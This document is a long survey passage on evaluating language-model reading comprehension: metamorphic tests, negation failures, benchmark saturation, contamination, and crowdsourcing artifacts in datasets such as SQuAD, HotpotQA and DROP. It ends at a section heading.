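Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic tests, the software engineering term for tests that check how a program's output changes when its input does. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such tests from earlier research and used 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. In about 560,000 trials, the models failed 18% of the time on average. In one failure, GPT-4 correctly answered that a sentence did not settle whether a man was performing, but when given a paraphrase of the sentence, it answered that he was.

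The true failure rate is probably lower, because some changes meant to preserve the answer alter the meaning. Cho and colleagues checked 937 of the apparent failures by hand, but their wording is unclear about whether about 60% were genuine or about 60% were false alarms. If the same share holds for all the trials, the models genuinely failed about 11% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second.

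*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which reports the same experiments, says that false alarms are hard to avoid because language is ambiguous. It adds that a failed test in ordinary software leads the developer to a particular piece of code, while a language model's mistake may come from billions of parameters trained on data the tester has never seen.

### Forty short questions

*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of people and LLMs on simple reading. It uses 40 yes-or-no questions, each about one or two short sentences with common verbs, people's names and no negation. In one item, the text is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the expected answer to whether Molly was kissed is no.

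Dentella and colleagues asked seven LLMs each question six times, three of them with an instruction to answer in one word. They also tested 400 people. GPT-4 got 83% right, Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%, and no other model did better than chance. People got about 90% right and rarely changed their answers when they saw a question again. The researchers concluded that the models "lack a real understanding of language".

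They point out that 51 people got perfect scores and GPT-4 did not, but this comparison is lopsided because it sets one model against the best eighth of the human group. Each person also answered only half of the questions. GPT-4 scored about seven points below the average person, a much smaller gap than the one between GPT-4 and most of the other models.

Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, repeated the test with 120 new people and argued that the original study had overestimated people and underestimated the models. Half of the participants saw each question on the same page as the sentences, as in the original study, and the other half saw it only after the sentences had disappeared. The table combines their results with the model scores from an earlier version of their paper, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*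 (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025).

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |

For judging reading, it is fairer to compare models with the people who could reread. An LLM has the whole text available while it answers, and so did the crowdworkers who answered SQuAD's questions. The people who could reread beat every model that Dentella and colleagues had tested, though they beat GPT-4 only narrowly. Rakshit and colleagues prefer to compare models with the people who couldn't reread, because people normally take in language once and in order.

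Their criticisms of the questions are more persuasive. In 40% of the items, the question is about actions that are usually mutual, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. Someone told that Molly kissed Donna may reasonably suppose that Donna kissed her back, but the expected answer doesn't allow for this. Both people and the weakest models made more mistakes on these items.

The marking was also unreliable. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to check the models' 840 longer answers. Using a threshold of 80% agreement, they changed 191 marks from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong. The corrections raise the models' average by about 16 percentage points. One correct answer that had been marked wrong was "Yes, Andrew was laughed at by Molly in this context".

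Newer models therefore no longer fail these questions. Their perfect scores are still limited evidence, because a model that gets all 40 questions right could have a true error rate of up to about 7%. The models might also have seen the questions in training. Rakshit and colleagues wrote new sentences for a separate grammar test to avoid this problem, but they reused the original 40 questions here.

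GPT-4 has also overtaken people, on average, at judging whether a sentence is grammatical. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* reports 80.3% accuracy for GPT-4 and 76.1% for people, although GPT-4 was worse at recognising ungrammatical sentences.

### Newer models and the word "not"

Dentella and colleagues left negation out of their questions because it was known to cause LLMs trouble, and it still does. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions from six benchmarks and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid would be a sensible answer. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form.

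The eight models tested repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. BERT made the same kind of mistake when it answered "Mark" to "Who is not an actor?", though that question was about a passage and many of these test general knowledge or images. When the newer models changed their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right type, such as another city.

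When models repeat their original answer to a negated question, part of the cause seems to be a bias towards certain answers. Models tended to have a favourite answer to negated questions, and they were especially likely to repeat the original answer when it was that favourite. They might also treat "not" as a slip and answer the question without it, since hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain. That would fit the finding that models repeated their answer more often when they were more confident of it, but it doesn't explain the effect of favourite answers.

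Yoon and colleagues also tried to correct the fault through training. The more confident the model was in its original answer, the harder their method pushes it away from that answer. This reduced the failures and harmed the model's general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did. The eight models they tested did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, so the size of the problem in those models is unknown.

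Behavioural tests measure only a model's answers, and a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the skill. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the inner workings of open models that often answered negation questions wrongly. Some components processed the negation correctly, but others, near the end of the computation, favoured simple shortcuts and overrode the correct processing. Switching off the shortcut components greatly improved the models' accuracy.

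Rakshit and colleagues found a similar gap on the 40 short questions. Llama 2 had answered about a third of them wrong in the original study, but when they measured the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, the right one was the most probable on all 40. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether four LLMs internally distinguish the person who acts from the person acted upon. Some components did so reliably, but the distinction influenced the models' overall representation of a sentence less than it influences people's. A model can therefore fail a question about who bothered whom even though some of its components encode the answer.

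## What does a near-perfect score still tell us?

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores hardly differ. GLUE and SuperGLUE were saturated within about two years of their release, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) counts SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP as saturated too. According to the paper, the best models usually score below 50% when a benchmark is released, and scores climb until they level off, often at 90% to 95%. Researchers usually attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions and move on to a harder test. Vendrow and colleagues checked whether faulty questions account for those errors.

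### Faulty questions and real mistakes

Researchers drew 250 random questions from each of the three reading benchmarks and gave them to several leading LLMs. They then read every question on which at least one model disagreed with the reference answer. They corrected wrong reference answers, discarded questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and added other acceptable answers. For example, one HotpotQA question asks which Mexican and American film actress Ethel Houbiers dubs into French. The reference answer was "Salma Hayek Pinault", so exact-match scoring would have marked "Salma Hayek" wrong.

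| | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions checked | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Discarded | 86 | 66 | 41 |
| Kept, with a wrong reference answer corrected | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Left in the cleaned set | 164 | 184 | 209 |
| Average errors per model before cleaning | 56.2 | 26.4 | 28.4 |
| Average errors per model after cleaning | 9.9 | 2.3 | 6.6 |

About a third of the SQuAD 2.0 sample was unusable, as was a quarter of the HotpotQA sample and a sixth of the DROP sample. Across 24 models available in January 2025, faulty items accounted for an average of 82% of errors on SQuAD 2.0, 91% on HotpotQA and 77% on DROP. The error count before cleaning was already lenient, because GPT-4o had accepted any answer that meant the same as the reference.

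The researchers revised the reference answers to 177 DROP questions, though only six had been wrong, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. Most of the other changes added other acceptable wordings, such as "one" and "1 scoring drive" for a question whose only reference answer was "1".

The field was therefore mostly right about these benchmarks, but some of the errors were real model mistakes. The next table gives the number of errors that eight of the 24 models made on the cleaned sets.

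| | SQuAD 2.0 (164 questions) | HotpotQA (184) | DROP (209) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 35 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 4 | 13 |
| Mistral Small | 21 | 10 | 25 |

Four models made no errors on HotpotQA, only o1 made none on DROP, and every model made at least three on SQuAD 2.0. Models have improved a lot since then, so the strongest ones of late 2026 would probably make fewer errors.

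Vendrow and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote before their wrong answers and found that some of these errors came from questions of the form "What happened second?" One asked which happened second, a Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that the blockade came first, but still gave it as the answer. The researchers generated more questions of this form, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small each failed more than 85% of them. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 97% on the cleaned DROP questions, with only seven errors in 209. A model can do this well on a benchmark and still fail almost every question of a particular kind, as BERT did on CheckList's tests.

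The cleaned sets have no human score, so we can't tell from them whether the models read better or worse than people. A fair comparison would also require adding people's valid but unexpected answers to the reference list, as the researchers did for the models. The researchers read only questions that at least one model had missed, so the sets still contain any faulty question on which every model matched the reference.

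### Questions the passage does not answer

SQuAD 2.0 lost the most questions, partly because of how its makers tried to stop models from answering by matching words. In the original SQuAD, every passage contains an answer, so a model only has to pick the span that seems most related to the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues added 53,775 unanswerable questions, whose answers are not in the passage. These make up about half of the development and test questions. Crowdworkers saw a paragraph with its existing questions and wrote up to five unanswerable ones. Each new question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer.

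One paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The new question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a model that looks for the name of a law near the right words will find the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

The new questions were hard for models at first. A type of model that scored 85.8 F1 on the original SQuAD scored 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where a program that never answered would have scored 48.9. When systems or people answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer that the worker who wrote the question had in mind.

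Workers writing unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0 had seven minutes per paragraph, or 84 seconds per question if they wrote all five. The quickest way to write one is to change a word in an existing question, so one worker changed "is" to "isn't" and produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" The question makes no sense, so a model that tries to answer it hasn't misread the passage.

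Rajpurkar and colleagues had checked 100 of the new questions and found that the passage did answer seven of them. Such a check doesn't catch a question like the one about Bahrain, because the passage doesn't answer it. The 2025 cleaning also removed questions that were unclear or had too many possible answers.

These questions may help explain why the 24 LLMs were right on about 78% of the SQuAD 2.0 sample before cleaning, while the best fine-tuned system on the 2021 leaderboard had reached about 91% on exact match. The figures come from different questions and marking, and some of the LLMs were small. But a fine-tuned system has trained on 43,498 unanswerable questions written to the same instructions, so it can learn what such questions usually look like. An LLM has to guess whether a muddled question counts as unanswerable. Some of the 2021 system's lead on SQuAD 2.0 could therefore come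 from having learned the crowdworkers' habits.

### How many questions a small difference needs

Even with flawless questions, a saturated benchmark must be very large to have the statistical power to show which of two models is better. Bowman and Dahl compare an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%, each of which removes a twentieth of the model's errors. They write that a few thousand questions are usually enough to detect the first, but the second needs about a hundred times as many.

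A rough calculation shows where the hundred comes from. When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help to decide which is better. Let q be the share of such questions and d the difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs about

n = 7.84 × q / d²

questions. Suppose the models at 80% and 81% differ on 3% of the questions. Then n is 7.84 × 0.03 / 0.0001, or about 2,350. If the models at 98% and 98.1% also differ on 3%, d² is a hundred times smaller and n is about 235,000.

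A factor of a hundred is near the upper limit, because two nearly perfect models have fewer errors on which to differ. If they differ on only 0.3% of the questions, n is about 23,500, which is only ten times the first figure but still more than the 8,862 questions in SQuAD 2.0's test set.

In January 2018, Alibaba's system beat the human exact-match score by 0.14 points. By the same formula, if the system and the crowdworkers had differed on 10% of the questions, a reliable comparison would have needed more than 400,000 questions, but the test had only 9,533.

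Cleaning a benchmark removes questions, which makes the scores less precise. On the 164 cleaned SQuAD 2.0 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made three errors and GPT-4o made seven, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Even a model with no errors on 184 HotpotQA questions could have a true error rate of up to about 1.6%.

### Contamination

A model may also score high because its training text contained the test questions and their answers.

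SQuAD's test set was secret, which protected the leaderboard. But researchers usually test LLMs on the development questions, which have been public, along with their answers, since 2016. HotpotQA's development questions have been public since 2018.

The most direct check is to search the training text for passages and questions from the benchmark. When OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020, it found overlaps with more than 90% of the items in SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. In every overlap its researchers inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the question and its answer. The overlap is unsurprising because both benchmarks take their passages from Wikipedia. Outsiders can't repeat the search for today's leading commercial models because the developers don't publish the training text.

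Another check is to compare a model's scores on questions it may have seen with its scores on questions it can't have seen. Miller and colleagues compared the scores of more than 100 SQuAD systems on the public development questions with their scores on the secret test questions. The two matched closely for all but three systems, which their developers had trained on the development questions.

They also wrote new questions about Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used. The later systems did not lose the most on these questions, though they had the most past results to learn from. This suggests that years of competition on the same test had not favoured systems that happened to suit its questions. F1 on the old and new questions differed by only 1.5 points on average, and XLNet, the best system, lost 2.7 points, the same as the researchers who answered the questions. But the new questions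 have been public since 2020, so they are no longer a clean test for LLMs.

A third check is to ask the questions without the passage, as in the test of Gemini 3 Flash on HotpotQA. However, a model that answers correctly may have learned the fact from Wikipedia rather than from the benchmark.

The cleaned benchmarks provide some indirect evidence that the LLMs were not just reciting answers. A model that had memorised SQuAD 2.0's answers would repeat the dataset's mistakes, but most of the LLMs' apparent errors came from disagreeing with the reference answer on faulty questions. The LLMs may still have remembered some answers, and it is unclear whether newer models are just reciting them.

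### The same kind of question about other kinds of text

A defender of SQuAD can accept all this and still argue that the benchmark may have served its purpose, which was to show researchers which systems were better, even if the scores were misleading. Miller and colleagues provide the best evidence for this defence. Besides the new Wikipedia questions, they collected about 10,000 questions on each of three other kinds of text: New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The table shows how far F1 fell below the scores on the original SQuAD.

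| Source of the passages | Average drop, SQuAD systems | Average drop, people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The systems' SQuAD scores were poor predictors of their scores on reviews and Reddit posts, but their ranking changed little. BERT-Large ranked eighth on both SQuAD and the Amazon questions, and a version of BiDAF went from 93rd to 95th. A straight line through the SQuAD and Amazon scores accounted for 89% of the variation between systems. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 extra points on Amazon reviews, so better systems lost less when the text changed. A team that chose its system by SQuAD score would usually have chosen well for product reviews too.

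There were exceptions near the top. XLNet fell from first place to fifth on the Amazon questions. On the New York Times questions it lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match, although close variants of the model did not.

Miller and colleagues couldn't explain why reviews and Reddit posts were so much harder for the systems. They compared the types of answer, the difference in grammar between question and passage, and the kinds of reasoning involved. In a hand-labelled sample, about a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions used world knowledge to link the question's words to the passage's, compared with 8% of SQuAD's. Adjusting for the mix of reasoning types explained almost none of the drop. Training on more data didn't reliably help either. Delphi, the best of the systems trained on six question-answering datasets, did better than any SQuAD system on Reddit and Amazon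 text. Many of the others handled the change of text little or no better than the SQuAD systems, and all scored well below people.

### Do better methods stay better on other benchmarks?

A system trained on SQuAD does badly on a different benchmark, but a method that beats its rivals when trained and tested on SQuAD might also beat them when trained and tested on the other one. To find out, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, trained and tested each of 20 methods on 32 benchmarks. The methods were published between 2016 and 2020 and ranged from early ones like BiDAF to successors of BERT.

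To compare two benchmarks, they looked at every pair of methods and checked whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead. They summed up the result with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The value of τ is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair of methods in the same order, and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. Across the 190 pairs formed by 20 methods, SQuAD's τ with a shortened version of HotpotQA was 0.92, which means that about 96% of the pairs were in the same order. Its τ was 0.84 with Natural Questions, whose questions come from people's web searches. With DROP it was 0.77, or about 88% of pairs, slightly below the 0.8 that Liu and colleagues treat as high.

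They conclude that although the field focused on a few benchmarks, its progress in those years was largely real and not specific to SQuAD, which is substantial evidence in the benchmarks' favour. But they tested only fine-tuned models, and all 20 methods had first succeeded on SQuAD.

Unlike most SQuAD questions, HotpotQA's were supposed to require combining facts. If the two benchmarks still nearly always agree on which method is better, one reason may be that the ability to combine facts improves along with reading in general, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Another may be that HotpotQA mostly tests the same abilities as SQuAD, which would fit the success of models that read one paragraph at a time.

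### Why the right order does not make a model human-level

Liu and colleagues also tried to find out how little a benchmark needs to rank methods as SQuAD does. They generated questions and passages by program, without any natural language. One such set had no linguistic structure and required no complex reasoning, but it still ranked the older methods, without BERT's kind of initial training on general text, much as SQuAD did. A richer set, which required a model to relate the question's words to the passage's in more complex ways, ranked all the methods much as SQuAD did. The artificial sets produced similar rankings only when they tested abilities that also help on human-written benchmarks, such as spotting shared words and paraphrases. The stories in bAbI, also generated by program, did not produce a similar ranking.

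A test without any language can't measure language understanding, even if it ranks methods correctly. So SQuAD's correct ranking of methods is no evidence that it measures understanding. It shows only that methods that do better on SQuAD are better at something other benchmarks also test.

A claim of human-level ability also requires scores to be comparable between people and models, and Miller and colleagues found that they weren't. XLNet had matched the practised researchers on the original SQuAD but fell more than ten points behind them on Amazon reviews. A system's score on one kind of text predicted its score on another fairly well, but people scored far higher on the new texts than would be expected of a system with the same SQuAD score. So even when a model has overtaken its rivals and matched people on Wikipedia paragraphs, we can't tell from those results how far behind people it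 is on other texts.

### What benchmark scores have in common

Research on LLMs has found similar overlap between tests. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on making benchmarks smaller. On some widely used benchmarks, including LongBench, which tests models on long documents, fewer than 20% of the questions gave nearly the same results as the full set. This works because many questions measure overlapping abilities, so a model's results on some largely predict its results on the rest. The researchers warn that a subset can preserve the overall ranking and still distort the gaps between models or reverse the order of two models with close scores.

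Kearns examined what the shared ability might be. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with statistical models in which a few hidden abilities produce all the scores. When researchers fit the same kind of model to LLM scores, one hidden factor dominates, and it seems to largely reflect the LLM's size, meaning its number of adjustable values. When Kearns treated size as a separate influence on an LLM's abilities, the statistical model fitted the scores better and no longer had the dominant factor.

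Kearns used results from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, so the finding may not apply to reading tests. If it does, benchmarks agree partly because larger models do better on nearly everything. Two tests with different names could then rank LLMs alike even if neither measures the ability it is named after.

Developers have largely stopped reporting the older reading tests. Vendrow and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that researchers rarely used benchmarks such as SQuAD and GLUE any more. HotpotQA is still used to test systems that search for text, as in the 2026 experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, but those scores reflect searching and memory as well as reading. DROP also lasted longer than SQuAD. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from an online textbook on training language models, names it among the tests used in summer 2024 for Tülu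 3, an open model. The lecture lists DROP under reasoning, next to BIG-Bench Hard, although the same questions were introduced in 2019 as a test of reading comprehension.

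## Is crowdsourcing the cause, and do other ways of writing tests do better?

Crowdworkers wrote most of the questions whose shortcuts researchers have exposed, so the way they worked is a plausible cause. At SQuAD's recommended pace, a worker spent 48 seconds on a question and earned 12 cents. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) warn that crowdsourcing platforms can become a "market for lemons", where bad employers are so common that workers gain more from speed than from care. Hurried workers also rely on personal habits and on the examples in the instructions, and a model can learn the resulting patterns.

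### A few writers, many questions

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three crowdsourced datasets that recorded who wrote each item. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, OpenBookQA of multiple-choice questions based on science facts, and CommonsenseQA of multiple-choice questions about everyday concepts, so none of them resembles SQuAD. The five most prolific writers produced about 70% of the items in CommonsenseQA (out of 132 writers), about 53% in OpenBookQA (out of 84), and 22% in MultiNLI (out of 380).

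Geva and colleagues found that BERT did better when each test item came with a code identifying its writer, information that wouldn't help someone who understood the item. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could have been chance. BERT could often identify the writer from the wording alone. Its F1 scores for the five main writers of CommonsenseQA were between 76 and 91, though it did much worse on MultiNLI's writers.

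The researchers then tested BERT on writers whose work was not in its training data. For OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five occasional writers. BERT scored 12 to 23 points lower on these groups than on random samples of the same size. The groups were small, with the 23-point drop based on about 44 questions, but BERT scored lower on all five. On the other two datasets, BERT did worse on half of the groups and better on the rest.

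Geva and colleagues tested whether an unfamiliar writer's questions are simply harder. They moved 10% to 30% of one prolific writer's items into the training data and tested BERT on the rest. If the items were just hard, a few examples should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers, so BERT had lacked something it could learn from the writer's other items. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed.

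Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets. SQuAD's makers separated the articles but not the writers, so a prolific worker's habits could help a model on the test. The risk seems greater for HotpotQA, where the most productive workers wrote more than 70% of the questions. This study didn't measure the effect on either dataset, and the MultiNLI result suggests that the effect shrinks when a dataset is large and has many writers.

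### Patterns copied from the instructions

Separating the writers doesn't help if they all copy the same examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) obtained the original instructions for 14 datasets, looked for the most common word pattern in the sample questions shown to workers, and counted how often it occurred in the questions the workers wrote.

| Dataset | Commonest pattern in the sample questions | Samples with it | Test questions with it |
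|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | "How many" field goals, yards, points, touchdowns or years | 7 of 10 | 62.5% |
| Quoref | "What is the name", "What is the full name" and so on | 4 of 11 | 60% |
| MC-TACO, questions about duration | "How long" | 3 of 3 | 87.6% |
| HotpotQA | "Which" or "what", then a verb such as "is" or "did" | 7 of 8 | 54.2% |

Across all 14 datasets, an average of 73% of the sample questions and 61% of the collected items shared the main pattern. The HotpotQA row is weak evidence, because many English questions start with "what is" no matter who writes them. The evidence is stronger for Quoref and MC-TACO, because the patterns became much less common when Parmar and colleagues had workers write new questions for both from instructions without samples.

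To see whether this inflates scores, the researchers compared models on questions with and without the pattern. After training on the full datasets, a model with 220 million parameters averaged an F1 of 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the others. A model more than three times as large averaged 54.8 and 53.4. The gap is modest and smaller for the larger model, and it may partly arise because questions without the pattern are harder. On DROP, scores were higher on questions without the pattern.

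The effect was much larger when the training set contained only questions with the pattern. On DROP, the F1 was then 75.7 on other questions with the pattern and 31.8 on questions without it. Copying therefore harms a dataset mainly by narrowing what it covers. Nearly two-thirds of DROP's test set consists of a few kinds of "how many" question, so a model's score mostly reflects those, even though DROP was meant to test arithmetic reasoning in general.

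### How habits turn single words into clues

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) explain mathematically how test writers' small habits become shortcuts. They start from an ideal test, which they call a competency problem, in which no single word gives any information about the answer. For example, to judge whether a film review is positive, a competent reader has to take in the whole sentence, because "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic. In an ideal test, half of the reviews containing "amazing" would be positive and half negative.

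Writers don't produce such data. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who thinks of an item from the ideal test and, if it pairs the word with the unexpected label, discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Out of 100 ideal items with "amazing", the writer keeps all 50 positive ones and 50(1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive items is then

50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

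If r is 0, half the items with "amazing" are positive, and if r is 1, all of them are. The researchers suggest only that biased writing produces similar results, not that people really write this way.

To find words affected by such a bias, they calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for three. A large z means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

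Suppose writers discard only one unexpected item in ten, so r is 0.1 and the share of positive items is 1/1.9, or 0.526. If the word occurs 100 times, z is 0.026 / 0.05, or about 0.5, and the bias could not be distinguished from chance. If it occurs 10,000 times, z is about 5.3. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI at once, which calls for a strict threshold of about 5, and this word would pass it. Collecting more data in the same way therefore leaves the bias the same size and makes it easier for a model to learn.

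SNLI has a very large number of such words, many of them ordinary. The strongest clues to the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits the earlier finding that workers wrote neutral sentences by adding a reason or purpose. Gardner and colleagues then gave single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher when the word had a high z for that label than when it had a low z. As they acknowledge, a one-word input is unnatural, so this doesn't show how much such words matter in a full sentence.

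The same account explains when more writers help. If one writer avoids pairing "amazing" with a negative label and another avoids pairing it with a positive one, their biases cancel out. This may be partly why MultiNLI, which had 380 writers, was least affected in Geva and colleagues' tests. Shared biases don't cancel out, and an obvious source of them is the instructions given to every writer.

Editing items afterwards can help too, but Gardner and colleagues calculate that the edits should change the answer only about half the time. If every edit reverses the answer, a word the editor leaves alone predicts the opposite answer just as strongly. They checked this on two of the contrast sets from 2020. The edits to BoolQ's yes-or-no questions often left the answer unchanged, and almost no words in the edited questions still predicted the answer. For the film reviews, where every edit reversed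 the label, about as many words predicted the label in the edited texts as in the originals.

This theory fits tasks with a few fixed labels better than it fits SQuAD, where the answer is a span of text that differs from passage to passage. SQuAD's main shortcut is the overlap between question and passage, which a test of single words can't detect.

### Shortcuts without a crowd

Datasets that were not crowdsourced also have shortcuts. Software generated bAbI, the Children's Book Test and WikiHop, and models could answer many of their questions when given only the question or only the passage. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) compares hand-labelled samples of several datasets. In the CNN set, which a program made by blanking out names in news summaries, 25% of the questions were ambiguous or unanswerable and only 2% required combining sentences. In SQuAD, which crowdworkers wrote, the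 figures were 5.4% and 11.9%, better on both counts.

Text that nobody wrote for a test can also contain such clues. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs with "ate", whereas in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs with "spaghetti". Gardner and colleagues found that in ordinary web text, the verb and preposition alone often predict which word the phrase belongs with. Some of these cases reflect the rules of English, but a model that relies on those two words alone will go wrong whenever the rest of the sentence requires the other reading.

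English exams written by teachers have this problem too. BERT did far better than a person could have on scrambled passages from RACE, a collection of these exams. Crowdworkers make the problem worse by rushing and copying examples, but it also occurs in tests written by professionals or generated by programs.

### What a better test would need

Bowman and Dahl set four requirements for a benchmark. A system that does well on it should do well on any fair test of the same task and kind of text. Its reference answers should be accurate and unambiguous. It should be hard enough, or large enough, to detect real differences between systems, and it should not reward social prejudice.

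The last requirement matters here because crowdworkers' stereotypes show up in the sentences they write, and a model that shares those stereotypes can gain points. Bowman and Dahl give the example of T5, which was among the best systems on SuperGLUE but was far more sensitive than people to irrelevant gender information when working out whom a pronoun referred to. They suggest adding separate tests to the main one, each for one kind of bias. In 2021 they believed that no benchmark for a difficult, general language task met all four requirements.

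Most proposed remedies aim to make questions harder. Harder questions help tell strong systems apart, which is the third requirement. Whether they also help meet the first depends on why they are hard, since a question can be hard just because it is obscure or ambiguous.

### Training the workers

Nangia and colleagues compared ways to manage a crowd by randomly assigning Mechanical Turk workers to four groups, each of which wrote about 1,500 multiple-choice questions on short passages. The baseline group only wrote questions. A second group also explained what made each question challenging. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote in several rounds, with feedback after each one, and only the better workers continued. The feedback came mostly from other workers in one of these groups and from language researchers in the other. About a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial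 reached the final round.

New workers then answered 500 questions from each group, with ten answers per question. Four of these answers and the question writer's own determined the reference answer, and a majority vote of the other six gave the human score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the questions where all five answers behind the reference agreed. The models had not trained on any of the questions, except in the last row, which covers each group's full set.

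| | Baseline | Explanations | Feedback from workers | Feedback from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | $1.75 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $3.76 |
| People | 99.1 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| RoBERTa | 92.1 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 85.4 |
| UnifiedQA, trained on 15 other datasets | 96.2 | 95.8 | 97.1 | 92.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the group's items without the questions | 69.9 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 52.0 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap between people and each model. It also produced the questions hardest to answer from the passage and options alone, although accuracy that way was still 52%, twice what guessing would give. Feedback from other workers cost more and achieved less, probably because the workers judged questions inconsistently. Explanations didn't make the questions harder. Of 100 explanations the researchers read, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, such as a remark that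 the question needs "good and deep knowledge".

The advantage of expert feedback is less clear on the full set of questions with ten answers. UnifiedQA trailed people by 3.0 points on the expert group's questions and 3.3 on the baseline's. The gap was no larger for the expert group because people also found its questions harder. The five answers used to set the reference all agreed on 58% of the expert group's questions and 71% of the baseline's, so some of the extra difficulty came from ambiguity. The expert group's questions look better only when the disputed ones are excluded.

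The baseline workers received no training, but they earned at least $15 an hour and had strong records on the platform. UnifiedQA still answered 93.6% of their questions correctly without being trained on any questions from that group. Decent pay and careful recruitment were not enough to produce questions that were hard for a model of 2021.

Another idea is to give workers harder passages. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, tried seven sources, including children's stories, school exams, old novels, magazine articles and passages from law and graduate school admission tests. They collected 620 questions on each and measured difficulty as human accuracy minus the average accuracy of eight models. The children's stories, from *MCTest*, gave the largest gap, at 21.1 points on the questions whose answers people agreed on. The law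 and graduate school passages gave 14.8 and the magazine articles 11.0.

Passage length was unrelated to the gap between people and models, and passages that a readability formula rated as harder gave slightly smaller gaps. Workers can write a demanding question about a simple story, while a dense passage causes both people and models to make mistakes. Workers wrote more questions about logic for technical arguments and more about time and place for stories. A benchmark therefore benefits from varied passages, even if difficult ones don't particularly help.

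### Writing questions to defeat a model

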